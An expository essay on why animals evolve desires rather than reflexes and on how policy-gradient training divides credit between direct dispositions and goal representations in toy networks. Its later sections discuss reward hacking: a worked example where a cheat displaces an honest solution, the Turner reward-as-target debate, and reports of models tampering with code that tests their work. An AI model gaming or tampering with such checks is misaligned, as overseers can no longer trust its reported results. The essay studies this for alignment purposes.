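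The case for having both motives doesn't account for the resources a second mechanism uses. Stich notes that people have no backup for a failing heart or liver, although one would obviously be useful. Suppose that a parent faces 1,000 occasions on which the child needs help, and that each failure lowers the child's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. On the figures above, adding the hedonistic route to the altruistic one prevents about 45 failures, which raises the child's chance of survival by 0.45 points. Selection will favour the second route if the food it uses lowers that chance by 0.1 points, but will work against it if the reduction is 1 point. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell whether Sober and Wilson's pluralistic parent would have had an advantage.

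Stich takes the argument about learning much more seriously. A disappointed parent might conclude only that this way of helping was a mistake, without giving up on helping. But the hedonistic parent depends on a belief that helping prevents or relieves bad feelings, and experience or a mistaken theory could undermine that belief. Losing it would be worse than sometimes failing to feel distress, because the parent would then provide care only by accident rather than most of the time.

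However, some belief-like states hardly respond to evidence. Stich calls them sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. One example is the grammatical rules that linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think people use to speak. A person can be completely wrong about these rules and still speak normally, because their opinions don't change the rules. Another example is a set of assumptions about physical objects that the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think are innate. In some experiments, these assumptions still influence adults who have learned a better theory. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were a state of this kind, evidence could not dislodge it. The desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as secure as an ultimate one.

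How well this works depends on what the fixed state represents. A parent who is permanently convinced that only helping will prevent bad feelings has no reason to look for another way to prevent them. But in the version where the parent already feels bad, the fixed state represents only that helping will end the feeling, so something else might end it too. Such a parent might take a pill for the distress or move out of earshot. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare would see no point in either. These parents could have been equally fit while no pill existed and leaving was difficult, so this is another case of mechanisms whose effects differ only outside the conditions that shaped them.

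In 2011, the philosopher Armin Schulz replied that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, that the others don't support everything Stich concluded from them, and that Sober and Wilson's case remains compelling. The disagreement is narrow, because Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists. An unshakeable belief could make hedonism as reliable as altruism, but selection would also have had to produce that belief, which an ultimate desire to help doesn't require. That seems a modest reason to favour altruism, though it would count for little if our ancestors already had the necessary belief and feelings for other purposes.

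### How an animal gets an ultimate desire

An ultimate desire doesn't have to be innate. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of psychological altruism by why an animal comes to have its desire to help. In the classical kind, the animal has the desire partly for the sake of those it helps. In the nonclassical kind, it has the desire for the animal's own sake, even though it may ultimately want another's welfare.

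Reward-based learning can produce the nonclassical kind. Suppose that adults praise a child for sharing, and the child gradually comes to want other people to be happy. If the child would now share without expecting praise, the desire is ultimate, even though the child has it only because it once brought a benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Piccinini and Schulz's later work, this kind of learning is very old (even sea slugs have it) and can give an animal new desires as well as new behaviours. So if an animal learned something through reward, we still don't know whether it acquired a disposition or a desire, and we can't conclude that it wants reward.

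Some ultimate desires may have no evolutionary explanation of their own, because a desire can arise by accident as a by-product of other motives. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) considers this kind of doubt about altruism.

### Why have desires and not only reflexes?

Sober and Wilson assumed that human parents act on desires, but many animals rely on much simpler mechanisms. The University of Kansas paper *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (2018) gives Schulz's example of the ant *P. barbatus*, whose cleaner ants carry anything, dead or alive, that smells of oleic acid to the refuse pile. Schulz contrasts the ants with Charlotte Lucas in *Pride and Prejudice*, who calmly considers her prospects and accepts a man she doesn't love.

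The ant's response is an action disposition, which biologists would usually call a reflex. Schulz's earlier paper *The benefits of rule following* defines animals with desires as those that consult explicit representations of what they ought to do. Such a representation is close to a goal representation, though Schulz's definition doesn't require the animal to represent the outcome of each action.

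Schulz developed this account in the book *Efficient Cognition* (2018) and summarises it in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*. Making decisions with representations is usually slower than reacting by reflex and takes more attention. If it evolved, it must have had benefits that outweighed these drawbacks. Schulz proposes that a purely reflexive animal needs a long list of responses, many of them redundant, while an animal that uses representations can manage with a shorter list or, for some decisions, none.

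An ape might have to decide whether to join a coalition. The offer could come from five high-ranking apes making a hand gesture, from the same five making an eye movement, or from seven lower-ranking apes. If all three offers are worth accepting, a reflexive ape needs a separate link from each perception to joining. An ape with belief-like representations can first recognise that an attractive coalition is present and has made an offer, and then needs only one link from this combination to joining. In another example from the book *Efficient Cognition*, discussed in Drayson's (2018) review of the same title, grouping perceptions in this way reduces 16 dispositions to 8.

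An animal could make this first saving by representing the world, even if it had no desires. Desire-like representations save more, because the animal can compute a response from what it wants instead of looking one up.

For example, suppose an animal encounters 50 kinds of situation and has 4 needs: food, water, warmth and safety. If it relies on reflexes, it needs a response for each combination of situation and most pressing need, which makes 200 entries. An animal with desires could instead store what each situation offers (50 entries), how much each need matters (4 entries), and a procedure for combining the two into a choice. If the procedure takes as much storage as 100 entries, the total is 154, so desires need less storage than reflexes.

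For S situations, N needs and a procedure that costs F entries, the animal with reflexes pays S × N and the animal with desires pays S + N + F. With 50 situations and a procedure that costs 100, the totals are:

| Needs | Reflexes | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 152 |
| 3 | 150 | 153 |
| 4 | 200 | 154 |
| 8 | 400 | 158 |

An animal with only two needs is better off with the table of reflexes. An animal with four needs can be too, since with 34 situations reflexes take 136 units and desires take 138. The comparison also favours desires, because it counts a record of everything a situation offers the same as a single response, and the record probably takes up more room. If each record took twice as many units, desires would take 204 units for the animal with 50 situations and 4 needs, slightly more than the 200 for reflexes.

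The difference is larger when something changes. Suppose a drought makes water scarce, so greater risks for a drink become worth taking. The reflexive animal may have to revise its response to thirst in all 50 situations, while the animal with desires changes the value of one need. Adams and Dickinson's rats seem to have done something similar when they pressed less for a pellet that had made them ill. If a single situation changes instead, such as when a waterhole dries up, the reflexive animal has to revise up to four entries and the other animal has to revise one.

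### Doing the same things or doing new ones

Other explanations put more weight on what representations make possible. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is the source of Schulz's point about redundant reflexes, emphasises the complexity of some animals' environments, and Ruth Millikan has a related view. According to Schulz, these theories explain representational decisions by the new things they let an animal do, whereas Schulz thinks such decisions mainly let it do the same things more efficiently. Schulz notes that, on both approaches, selection favours representations in much the same environments.

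The philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this in a comment on Schulz's summary, suggesting that an animal might make some decisions only because it can represent the options. Schulz agreed that an animal relying on reflexes would struggle with some decisions about causes. An animal that represents A as the cause of both B and C may see at once that it should change A, not C, to bring about B. But Schulz argued that a sophisticated reflexive animal could get the same result by quickly learning that changing A works better.

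It would still need to try changing A, though, while an animal that represents the cause may not. This difference hardly matters when mistakes do little harm. But when the first mistake could be fatal, or the opportunity comes only once, the ability to act correctly without practice does more than save effort. Schulz accepts that representations may have such benefits.

Several economists have developed a version of the argument that depends more on new situations. They describe desires with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options an individual prefers. Robson argues that utility evolved because it helps animals deal with novelty and complexity. The paper compares natural selection to an employer who can either prescribe every action or reward outcomes. Rewarding outcomes may work better if the employer can't foresee every circumstance.

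Robson also gives a cost comparison much like the one above. Suppose that an animal has to choose between pairs of foods from a set of N. It could store the right choice for each pair, at a cost of d per pair, or store one utility for each food, at a cost of c per food plus a fixed cost C for the ability to compare them:

Table of pairs: d × N(N − 1)/2

Utilities: C + cN

If c and d are both 1 and C is 100, the table needs fewer entries than the utilities for up to 15 foods. With 16, the animal would need 120 entries for the pairs but 116 for the utilities, and the difference grows quickly after that. Utilities can replace the table because the foods have a consistent order. If berries are better than leaves and leaves are better than bark, the animal doesn't need a separate entry for berries and bark.

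### Why animals don't simply want descendants

Robson points out that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. This may help explain why animals don't simply desire descendants and treat everything else as a means, even if selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. An animal that tried two foods and counted its young would often reach the wrong conclusion by chance. But it eats many times, so if it has a utility for food that reflects what helped its ancestors reproduce, it can learn quickly which places provide more. In an experiment Robson cites, great tits had to find out which of two places gave food more often. They gave up some food early on to explore, and came within 5% of the best possible result.

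Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proves that an individual with such a utility function can adapt quickly to probabilities it knows nothing about, using a simple rule that involves no beliefs about them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that the individual usually has information that its evolutionary history can't supply, such as where the food is today. An inherited desire for food lets it combine this information with what its evolutionary history does supply.

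Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when a desire for something other than descendants is useful. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating something risky. Accepting leads to success (surviving to reproduce, for example) with one probability and rejecting with another. Success has a utility of 1, and accepting may have an additional utility, y. Let Δ be the true difference between the two probabilities and δ the individual's estimate of it. The individual accepts when y + δ is above zero. The best value of y satisfies

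E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

This means that when the individual is exactly undecided, the two choices should on average be equally good. If its estimates are correct when it thinks the options are equal, y should be zero, and it needs no desire other than for success. Otherwise, selection favours a further desire that corrects the error.

In one of their examples, the individual knows its exact chance of success if it accepts, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. If it rejects, its chance is always one-third, but its estimates of this chance are uninformative and also vary evenly between 0 and 1. When it thinks the options are equally good, accepting is better by one-sixth on average. The best value of y is one-third, so the individual should like eating for its own sake and accept even when it thinks eating is slightly worse.

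Selection could perhaps correct the beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an animal that likes carrots a little more is much easier to produce than one born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body. Mutation can produce small differences in liking, and selection can favour those that work best, however complicated the reasons. This is an argument from availability, which is one of Sober and Wilson's criteria, and it may explain why people want food and sex more consistently than they want descendants.

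In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen criticises Robson's explanation of inherited utility functions for ignoring relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, including specialised mental modules and "fast and frugal" heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information. Samuelson and Swinkels's result similarly assumes an individual that already chooses by weighing utilities. It shows which desires work best for that individual, but doesn't show that an animal must choose that way.

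### Objections to the efficiency account

Drayson doubts that Schulz has shown representations to be more efficient. Schulz writes as if both kinds of animal store dispositions and consider which to use. But a reflexive animal has connections that respond when stimulated, not a table that it consults, and these connections use energy but not attention. In the example with 50 situations, we can't compare 200 with 154 unless a connection and a step of reasoning use resources that can be measured in the same unit. Drayson also notes that Schulz doesn't say how to measure efficiency. It could be performance minus effort or performance divided by effort, which might rank two animals differently.

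The claim that reflexes are harder to change has the same problem. Drayson sees no reason why a reflexive animal would need concentration to alter its responses. That seems right, but the animal still has to alter each response. If it does so by learning, it may need experience of many separate situations, which takes time even if it takes no attention. The argument from changing conditions therefore seems stronger than the argument from storage.

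Schulz also argues that an animal with a shorter table can function with a nervous system that is smaller or uses less energy. The main evidence is synaptic pruning, the loss of connections between nerve cells as a mammal's brain develops. Drayson replies that fewer connections are more efficient only if the energy saved outweighs any loss of speed or accuracy. The benefit would also depend on what the animal did with the energy. A larger body, for instance, is useful only where there is enough food to sustain it. Selection could have produced representational decisions only if differences in the ability to make them were heritable, which Drayson says Schulz doesn't discuss.

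Sometimes an animal's body makes representation unnecessary. A female cricket can find a chirping male without any internal representation of where he is, because her hearing organs are positioned so that the sound of his chirp steers her towards him. Drayson points out that Schulz's book addresses a different challenge, from philosophers who think that notebooks and other external objects can be part of a mind, and that it doesn't rule out that selection often favoured solutions like the cricket's. The cricket shows that a behaviour can look goal-directed and still need very few dispositions, so there is no long table of them for desires to replace. It is less clear that an ape's body could make representation unnecessary when the ape has to choose a coalition.

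Commenters on Schulz's summary questioned where reflexes end and representations begin. Bill Skaggs suggested that daily biological rhythms are among the most primitive representations, since levels of certain molecules represent the time of day even in bacteria. These rhythms seem to be useful because light is an unreliable sign of the time (a cloud can block it), not because they shorten a list of responses. Schulz answered that an organism that uses light to form an internal state for "day" or "night" has a representation, but one that reacts to an internal clock is responding by reflex to something it perceives inside itself. Another commenter noted that even reflexes usually involve several layers of processing in the nervous system. Schulz allowed that reflexes and representations might differ only in degree.

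Drayson's most general objection is that a representation's efficiency depends on how the animal encodes it and which processes use it. In the worked example, it depends on how many entries the combining procedure takes. If the procedure takes 100 entries, desires are more efficient for an animal with four needs, but if it takes 150, they are not. No one has measured what the procedure requires in a real brain.

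### When selection favours each mechanism

In animals, reflexes do best where a few cues are enough to identify the right response and that response stays right for many generations. The smell of oleic acid is presumably a good enough sign of a corpse for an ant, and occasionally mistaking a living nestmate for a corpse does the colony little harm. Reflexes also have an advantage when there is no time to think.

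Schulz's account predicts that desires will evolve where the right response depends on many different perceptions, where the animal can work out that response fairly easily, and where conditions often change. An ape's choice of coalition fits this description well. Offers come in many forms, and their value changes whenever apes join or leave the group. The choice is still fairly easy to work out, because an ape can often take its time and only a few facts matter, such as the size of the coalition and the ape's own rank.

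Between these cases, an animal may have a desire so strong that it works almost like a reflex. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the less informative an individual's estimates of an action's benefit are, the stronger its desire to act should be, if the action is good on average. Suppose that an action raises the chance of success by 0.1 on average when the individual thinks it makes no difference. If the true benefit rises by half as much as the individual's estimate, the best value of y is 0.2, and the individual will sometimes decline. If the benefit rises by only a twentieth as much, the best value is 2, which is twice the utility of success, so the individual will act whatever it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can stop for only a few seconds and are unlikely ever to have good evidence against.

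Whether an animal should inherit a desire or learn it depends on how stable the desire's value is. Piccinini and Schulz argue that an unlearned desire to help others is adaptive if helping is reliably beneficial from one generation to the next. If it isn't, but individuals can learn when helping is beneficial, selection favours learning the desire. Having two separate motives for the same behaviour is worthwhile only if failure does serious harm, the motives tend to fail on different occasions, and the second one takes few resources to maintain.

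An animal that understands how a means leads to something it already wants doesn't need a separate desire for the means. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people who like sex, and know which behaviours lead to it, don't also need to like courtship. An ultimate desire for the means is more useful when the connection has held for many generations but is too slow or too uncertain for one individual to discover. For example, nobody has enough children to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births.

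## How a gradient update divides credit between mechanisms

The algorithm that trains a neural network calculates a separate adjustment for every parameter. So if a disposition and a goal representation could both send the cleaning robot to the bin, we can work out exactly how much each gains when the robot earns a reward. By contrast, nobody can go back and measure how much natural selection strengthened each of a parent's motives for feeding a child.

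### One policy-gradient step

Suppose the robot is holding a crisp packet and can see the bin. Its network gives a probability of 50% to driving to the bin and 50% to wandering off. The robot drives to the bin, drops the packet in and earns a reward of 1. Many reinforcement learning algorithms would then apply some version of the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π(action | situation)

As before, θ is the list of parameters and η is the step size. π(action | situation) is the probability the network gave to the action the robot took. The advantage, A, is how much more reward followed than the robot usually earns from that situation. If it usually earns 0.5, the advantage here is 0.5. ∇ log π lists, for each parameter, how quickly the logarithm of the action's probability would rise as that parameter increased.

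If the result was better than usual, the update moves every parameter in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. A parameter moves further if it has more influence on that probability, and all of them move further if the result was much better than usual. If the result was worse than usual, the advantage is negative and the update makes the action less probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to learning from labelled examples, except that the labels are the robot's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

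The robot takes many actions before a packet lands in the bin, and the algorithm applies the formula to each of them, using the reward that followed. If the robot spun round on the way, this update makes spinning more probable too. That mistake tends to disappear over many attempts, because attempts without spinning do at least as well. Subtracting the usual reward makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average. In the version *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the algorithm trains a second set of parameters to estimate the usual reward while it trains the policy.

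Credit assignment is the division of an update among the parameters that contributed to an action. Rewards only roughly indicate which of a robot's many actions helped, but for any one action, the gradient gives each parameter's share of the update exactly.

### A network with two routes

The following network is only an illustration, with made-up numbers and far fewer parameters than any real policy. It gives the action "drive to the bin" a score:

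score = w + ab + c

The action becomes more probable as the score rises. The weight w is a single connection from a detector for "holding litter, bin in view" to the motor, so it is a direct disposition. The weight a connects the same detector to a unit that represents "litter in the bin", and b connects that unit to the motor. A signal on this longer route passes through both connections, so it adds their product to the score. Training doesn't change the constant c.

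If w rises slightly, the score rises by the same amount. If a rises slightly, the score rises by only b times as much, because the signal still has to pass through b. Similarly, the effect of b depends on a. The rest of the calculation is the same for all three weights. With a step size of 0.4, an advantage of 0.5 and a probability of about 50%, it comes to a common step of 0.1:

Δw = 0.1

Δa = 0.1 × b

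Δb = 0.1 × a

Suppose the network is almost untrained, with w = 0, a = b = 0.1 and c = 0. One update raises w to 0.1, so the direct route gains 0.1. The same update raises a and b to 0.11 each, which takes their product from 0.01 to 0.0121. The goal route therefore gains 0.0021, about a fiftieth of the direct route's gain.

Now suppose pretraining has already set a and b to 2, and c is −3.99, so the total score and the robot's behaviour are the same as before. The direct route again gains 0.1. But a and b each rise to 2.2, which takes their product from 4 to 4.84, so the goal route gains 0.84.

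A network that starts from scratch therefore learns the shorter route first, while a strong existing route takes most of the credit even if it is longer. The robot did the same thing for the same reward in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the weights it started with. (A penalty on large weights, which engineers often add, would change these numbers.)

In the first case, the direct route got nearly all the credit, even though it began at zero and so did nothing to produce the action. A parameter's update depends on how much changing it would have raised the action's probability, rather than on how much it contributed to the action. If a and b had both been exactly zero, neither would have changed, because raising either one alone would have had no effect.

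This arithmetic does not make the middle unit a goal. If the unit can only switch on one motor, it is a trigger with an extra step, and it fails Ward's test of reaching the same outcome through different behaviours. A real goal representation would need many more weights, including some that predict where actions lead, so it is probably even harder to learn from scratch than the toy network suggests.

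### When many situations share a route

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derive the same dependence for a much larger family of networks, in which gates switch connections on or off for each input. The update to a connection is a sum over all the routes that pass through it, so a connection on many routes learns faster. Each term in the sum depends on the other weights along that route and on how much error remains to correct.

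This can reverse the result of the toy network. Suppose there are 100 situations, each with its own w and its own a, but all using the same b. If the algorithm adds up the steps from all 100, each w gains 0.1 and each a rises to 0.11, as before. But b receives 100 contributions of 0.01 and rises from 0.1 to 1.1. In every situation, the goal route rises from 0.01 to 0.121, a gain of 0.111, slightly more than the direct route's gain of 0.1.

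Saxe and colleagues studied networks that had to carry information from any of several inputs to any of several outputs. A network could do this through a separate route for each input-output pair or through one shared middle section, and either would fit the training data perfectly. Saxe and colleagues describe learning as a race between routes, which the shared one tends to win because it learns faster. Once training covered about 40% of the pairs, the networks also handled pairs they had never trained on. The pattern held when the inputs were altered photographs and handwritten digits.

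The result depended on starting with small random weights. Networks that started with large ones learned the training pairs just as well but failed on new pairs, because they could fit the data with their existing random connections and never developed a shared representation. So large initial weights favour the longer route only if they already form a useful one. In the toy network, pretraining is assumed to have formed it. The shared representations in these experiments also stood for what the input was rather than an outcome to bring about.

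### Why learning one route slows the other

As the robot becomes more reliable, each update has less left to improve. The average common step is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of driving to the bin. For a toy network that starts from scratch and learns in very small steps, the two routes grow like this:

| Probability of driving to the bin | Direct route (w) | Goal route (ab) | Average step, relative to the first |
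|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 90% | 1.82 | 0.38 | 36% |
| 99% | 2.64 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 99.65% | 2.82 | 2.82 | 1.4% |

If engineers stop training when the robot drives to the bin 90% of the time, its behaviour depends mostly on the disposition. The goal route grows faster and faster relative to the direct one, because a and b strengthen each other, but by then the updates have become very small. In the toy network, the goal route therefore catches up only after a long delay. If a and b start at 2 instead, the goal route has gained 1.99 by the time the probability reaches 90%, and the disposition only 0.20.

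*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect in networks that sort inputs into classes. In the paper's simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some of them. Once the network recognises the common feature, it classifies most examples correctly, so it learns the rarer feature much more slowly.

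Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a precise definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂\* the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂\* / d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening feature 1 makes the trained network less responsive to feature 2 when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the data links them in a particular way.

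They also trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. Then they moved the points slightly, so that a line could just fit between the groups. The network now relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting didn't bring the curve back, but penalising the network for very confident outputs did.

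The proof covers only two classes and two features, in extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. It therefore can't show how a network builds a goal representation. But starvation has the same cause here as in the toy network, since in both cases the updates shrink as the right answer becomes more probable. If the bin is always in plain sight, a robot that has learned to drive towards visible bins makes few mistakes from which it could learn to represent where the bin is. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant one remains reliable in new situations.

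### Actions that the policy never tries

The update formula contains only the action that the robot took. An action the robot never tries earns no credit of its own, however much reward it would have brought. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when a policy learns from its own behaviour, how often an action appears in the data depends on how probable the policy makes it. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of pressing a door handle, and then a 1% chance of pushing the door. It will open the door about once in 10,000 attempts, and until then training can't reward it for getting through.

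Language models have the same problem. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to train the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write models of business processes. The algorithm compared several of the model's answers to the same request and reinforced the better ones. At first the answers were all so poor that ranking them produced only noise. Training worked much better when the model first learned to copy good examples. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that what a model already tends to output limits what it can gain from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

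A model's existing behaviour depends on its earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a language model at various points during its pretraining and found it effective from very early on. For harder problems, the choice of pretraining data mattered more than model size.

Even when the policy tries every option, an early lead can grow. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published by the research group Geodesic in July 2026, studies a policy that stores one score for each option. The average update to a score is the option's probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose two methods of binning litter always succeed and earn 1, and a third always fails and earns 0. The policy starts out using the successful methods 30% and 20% of the time and the failing one 50%. Both successful methods have an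 advantage of 0.5, but the average updates to their scores are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.10. If the steps are very small, the successful methods' probabilities are about 82% and 17% when the failing method's has fallen to 1%.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves the general result for a mixture of fixed policies. The weaker policies disappear from the mixture, and among those that earn the most reward, the ratio of a more probable policy's probability to a less probable one's keeps rising. Real training uses a limited number of attempts for each update, so chance also affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally good and equally probable options often ended up strongly favouring one, depending on what the policy happened to try early on.

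A head start can temporarily outweigh a difference in reward. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.8 on average and a cheat always earns 1. If the policy tries the honest solution 30% of the time, the cheat 5%, and something that earns nothing the rest, the average reward is 0.29. The honest solution's score then rises about four times as fast as the cheat's. But once the policy is honest 95% of the time and cheats 5%, the average is 0.81, so the honest solution earns slightly less than average and the cheat earns much more. If training continues long enough, the cheat replaces the honest solution.

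The same calculation applies when the options are motives instead of actions. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes two motives that produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Their starting proportions determined which came to dominate. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward specifies a model's motives even less fully than it specifies its actions, so developers should influence which motives a model explores.

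The best experimental evidence that training can select among existing policies comes from Barzdukas and colleagues. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model initially played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name, and the model came to play Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

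The model could still answer the questions it now refused, so training had changed which policy it used rather than what it knew. However, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the two characters. Alice also earned more reward than Bob on questions labelled A, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when two mechanisms earn equal reward.

### Does training for reward create a desire for reward?

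In the policy-gradient formula, reward affects the size and direction of the update, but the network needn't represent the reward. Turner's influential *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this point, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Many researchers had assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise its reward.

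In one of Turner's examples, an AI puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. As it works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and its own gripper, so the updates strengthen the computations that use this information. If the AI later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no reason to press the button unless something in it already favours reward. Turner compares asking why the AI wouldn't come to pursue reward to asking why an AI trained in a blue room wouldn't come to pursue blue walls.

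Turner answered the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants without making them care only about descendants.

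Turner also appealed to exploration. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward eventually, but only under conditions such as trying every action. An agent that met these conditions would eventually be drawn to a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world, but a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. And an AI that cares about tidying and understands its own training might avoid the reward button because pressing it would make it care less about tidying. This last argument assumes that the AI already has a goal and can predict its own updates, so it doesn't apply to a disposition robot that bumps into the button by accident. Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what the button does.

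The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and the toy network shows why it can fail. The update strengthened the direct route, which had contributed nothing to the robot's action, more than the route that had contributed.

Training can still strengthen a representation of reward. Suppose the toy network has a third route, through a unit that represents "this will earn reward", and that both of its weights are already 2. That route would gain 0.84 from the same update, as much as the strong goal route. Turner accepted that this could happen. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more motivated by reward. Turner expected such motives to be secondary, because an AI would usually learn to care about its tasks first.

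A system that represents reward may also get more of it. If a faulty sensor counts litter dropped beside the bin, a robot that aims for reward can exploit the fault, while one that aims to get litter into the bin won't. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this competition between reasoning about reward and learning a task directly. With a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more effective and the direct skill improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the direct skill. The model assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

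Later debate was partly about which algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had added a note to his essay in 2023 saying that it addressed policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of the world. An agent with built-in planning, such as PlaNet, does represent reward, because its engineers designed it that way.

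Olli Järviniemi wrote a review ranking the essay among the best posts of its year, later withdrew it, and then reinstated it with a clarification. Järviniemi still thought it was wrong to assume that trained systems must care about reward, but considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

In December 2025, Turner revisited the argument in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. By then, language models often found unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. Turner called this specification gaming, which a model can do without representing reward, and distinguished it from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

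But Turner also gave up one of the original arguments. Its premise was that a system begins reinforcement learning without any concept of reward, so other motives would form first. Language models already have that concept from pretraining, so they may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen from the start. Turner therefore considered reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicted that it wouldn't arise spontaneously.

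One reply suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 were already somewhere in between. They seemed to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant, and they sometimes tampered with the code that tested their work. The commenter doubted that this motive went far beyond certain kinds of programming. The behaviour could come from a represented outcome, such as "the tests pass", or from a collection of dispositions that programming problems trigger.

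## What training favours when two mechanisms behave alike

If a language model that aims to make the tests pass and one that relies on dispositions write the same programs, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour either mechanism. Other influences can favour one, including penalties on large weights, the number of situations in which the network uses the same connection, noise during training, and the number of layers in the network.

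Mechanisms that seem to behave alike often differ slightly. For example, two mechanisms might both make the right answer the network's top answer, but one gives it a probability of 99% and the other 99.9%. A common loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is about 0.01 for the first mechanism and about 0.001 for the second. Over a long training run, a gap of this size can determine which mechanism lasts.

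### The cost of large weights

Engineers often add a penalty, known as weight decay, to keep a network's weights small:

total loss = L(θ) + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network fits its training data, L(θ) is close to zero, and most further improvement comes from shrinking the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives this for very weak penalties, where the network first fits the data and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights through solutions that fit equally well. So weight decay could replace dispositions with a goal representation, or the reverse, while behaviour in training stays the same.

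The toy network shows which way the penalty pushes. A direct weight w, or a product ab that passes through the unit for "litter in the bin", could raise the score for driving to the bin. Now suppose the robot has to reach the score z in k different contexts. If each context has its own direct weight, every one of them must equal z, so the sum of squares is:

Separate responses: kz²

Alternatively, each context can have its own weight a into the "litter in the bin" unit, while all of them share the weight b from that unit to the motor. Each a must then equal z/b. The sum of squares is kz²/b² + b², which is smallest when b² = z√k:

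Shared unit: 2z√k

Sharing needs less weight when k is greater than 4/z². At z = 1, the two arrangements need the same weight with four contexts, and sharing needs less with five or more. At z = 0.5, sharing needs less only with more than 16 contexts. The reduction comes from the single large b, which allows all the a's to be small.

A network can also use both routes at once, and that is cheaper still. If z√k is greater than 1, the smallest sum of squares is 2z√k − 1. Each direct weight is then 1/√k, and the shared unit supplies the rest of the score. For z = 1:

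| Contexts | Separate responses | Shared unit | Cheapest mixture | Shared unit's part of the score in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 67% |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 9 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 19 | 90% |

Even with 100 contexts, weight decay would still leave weak dispositions beside a strong shared route, a mild version of what Carlsmith calls a messy system. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) derives a similar mixture for a network that learns to rank items when some pairs break the ranking. Keeping the weights small leads the network to combine a general ranking with separate corrections for particular pairs.

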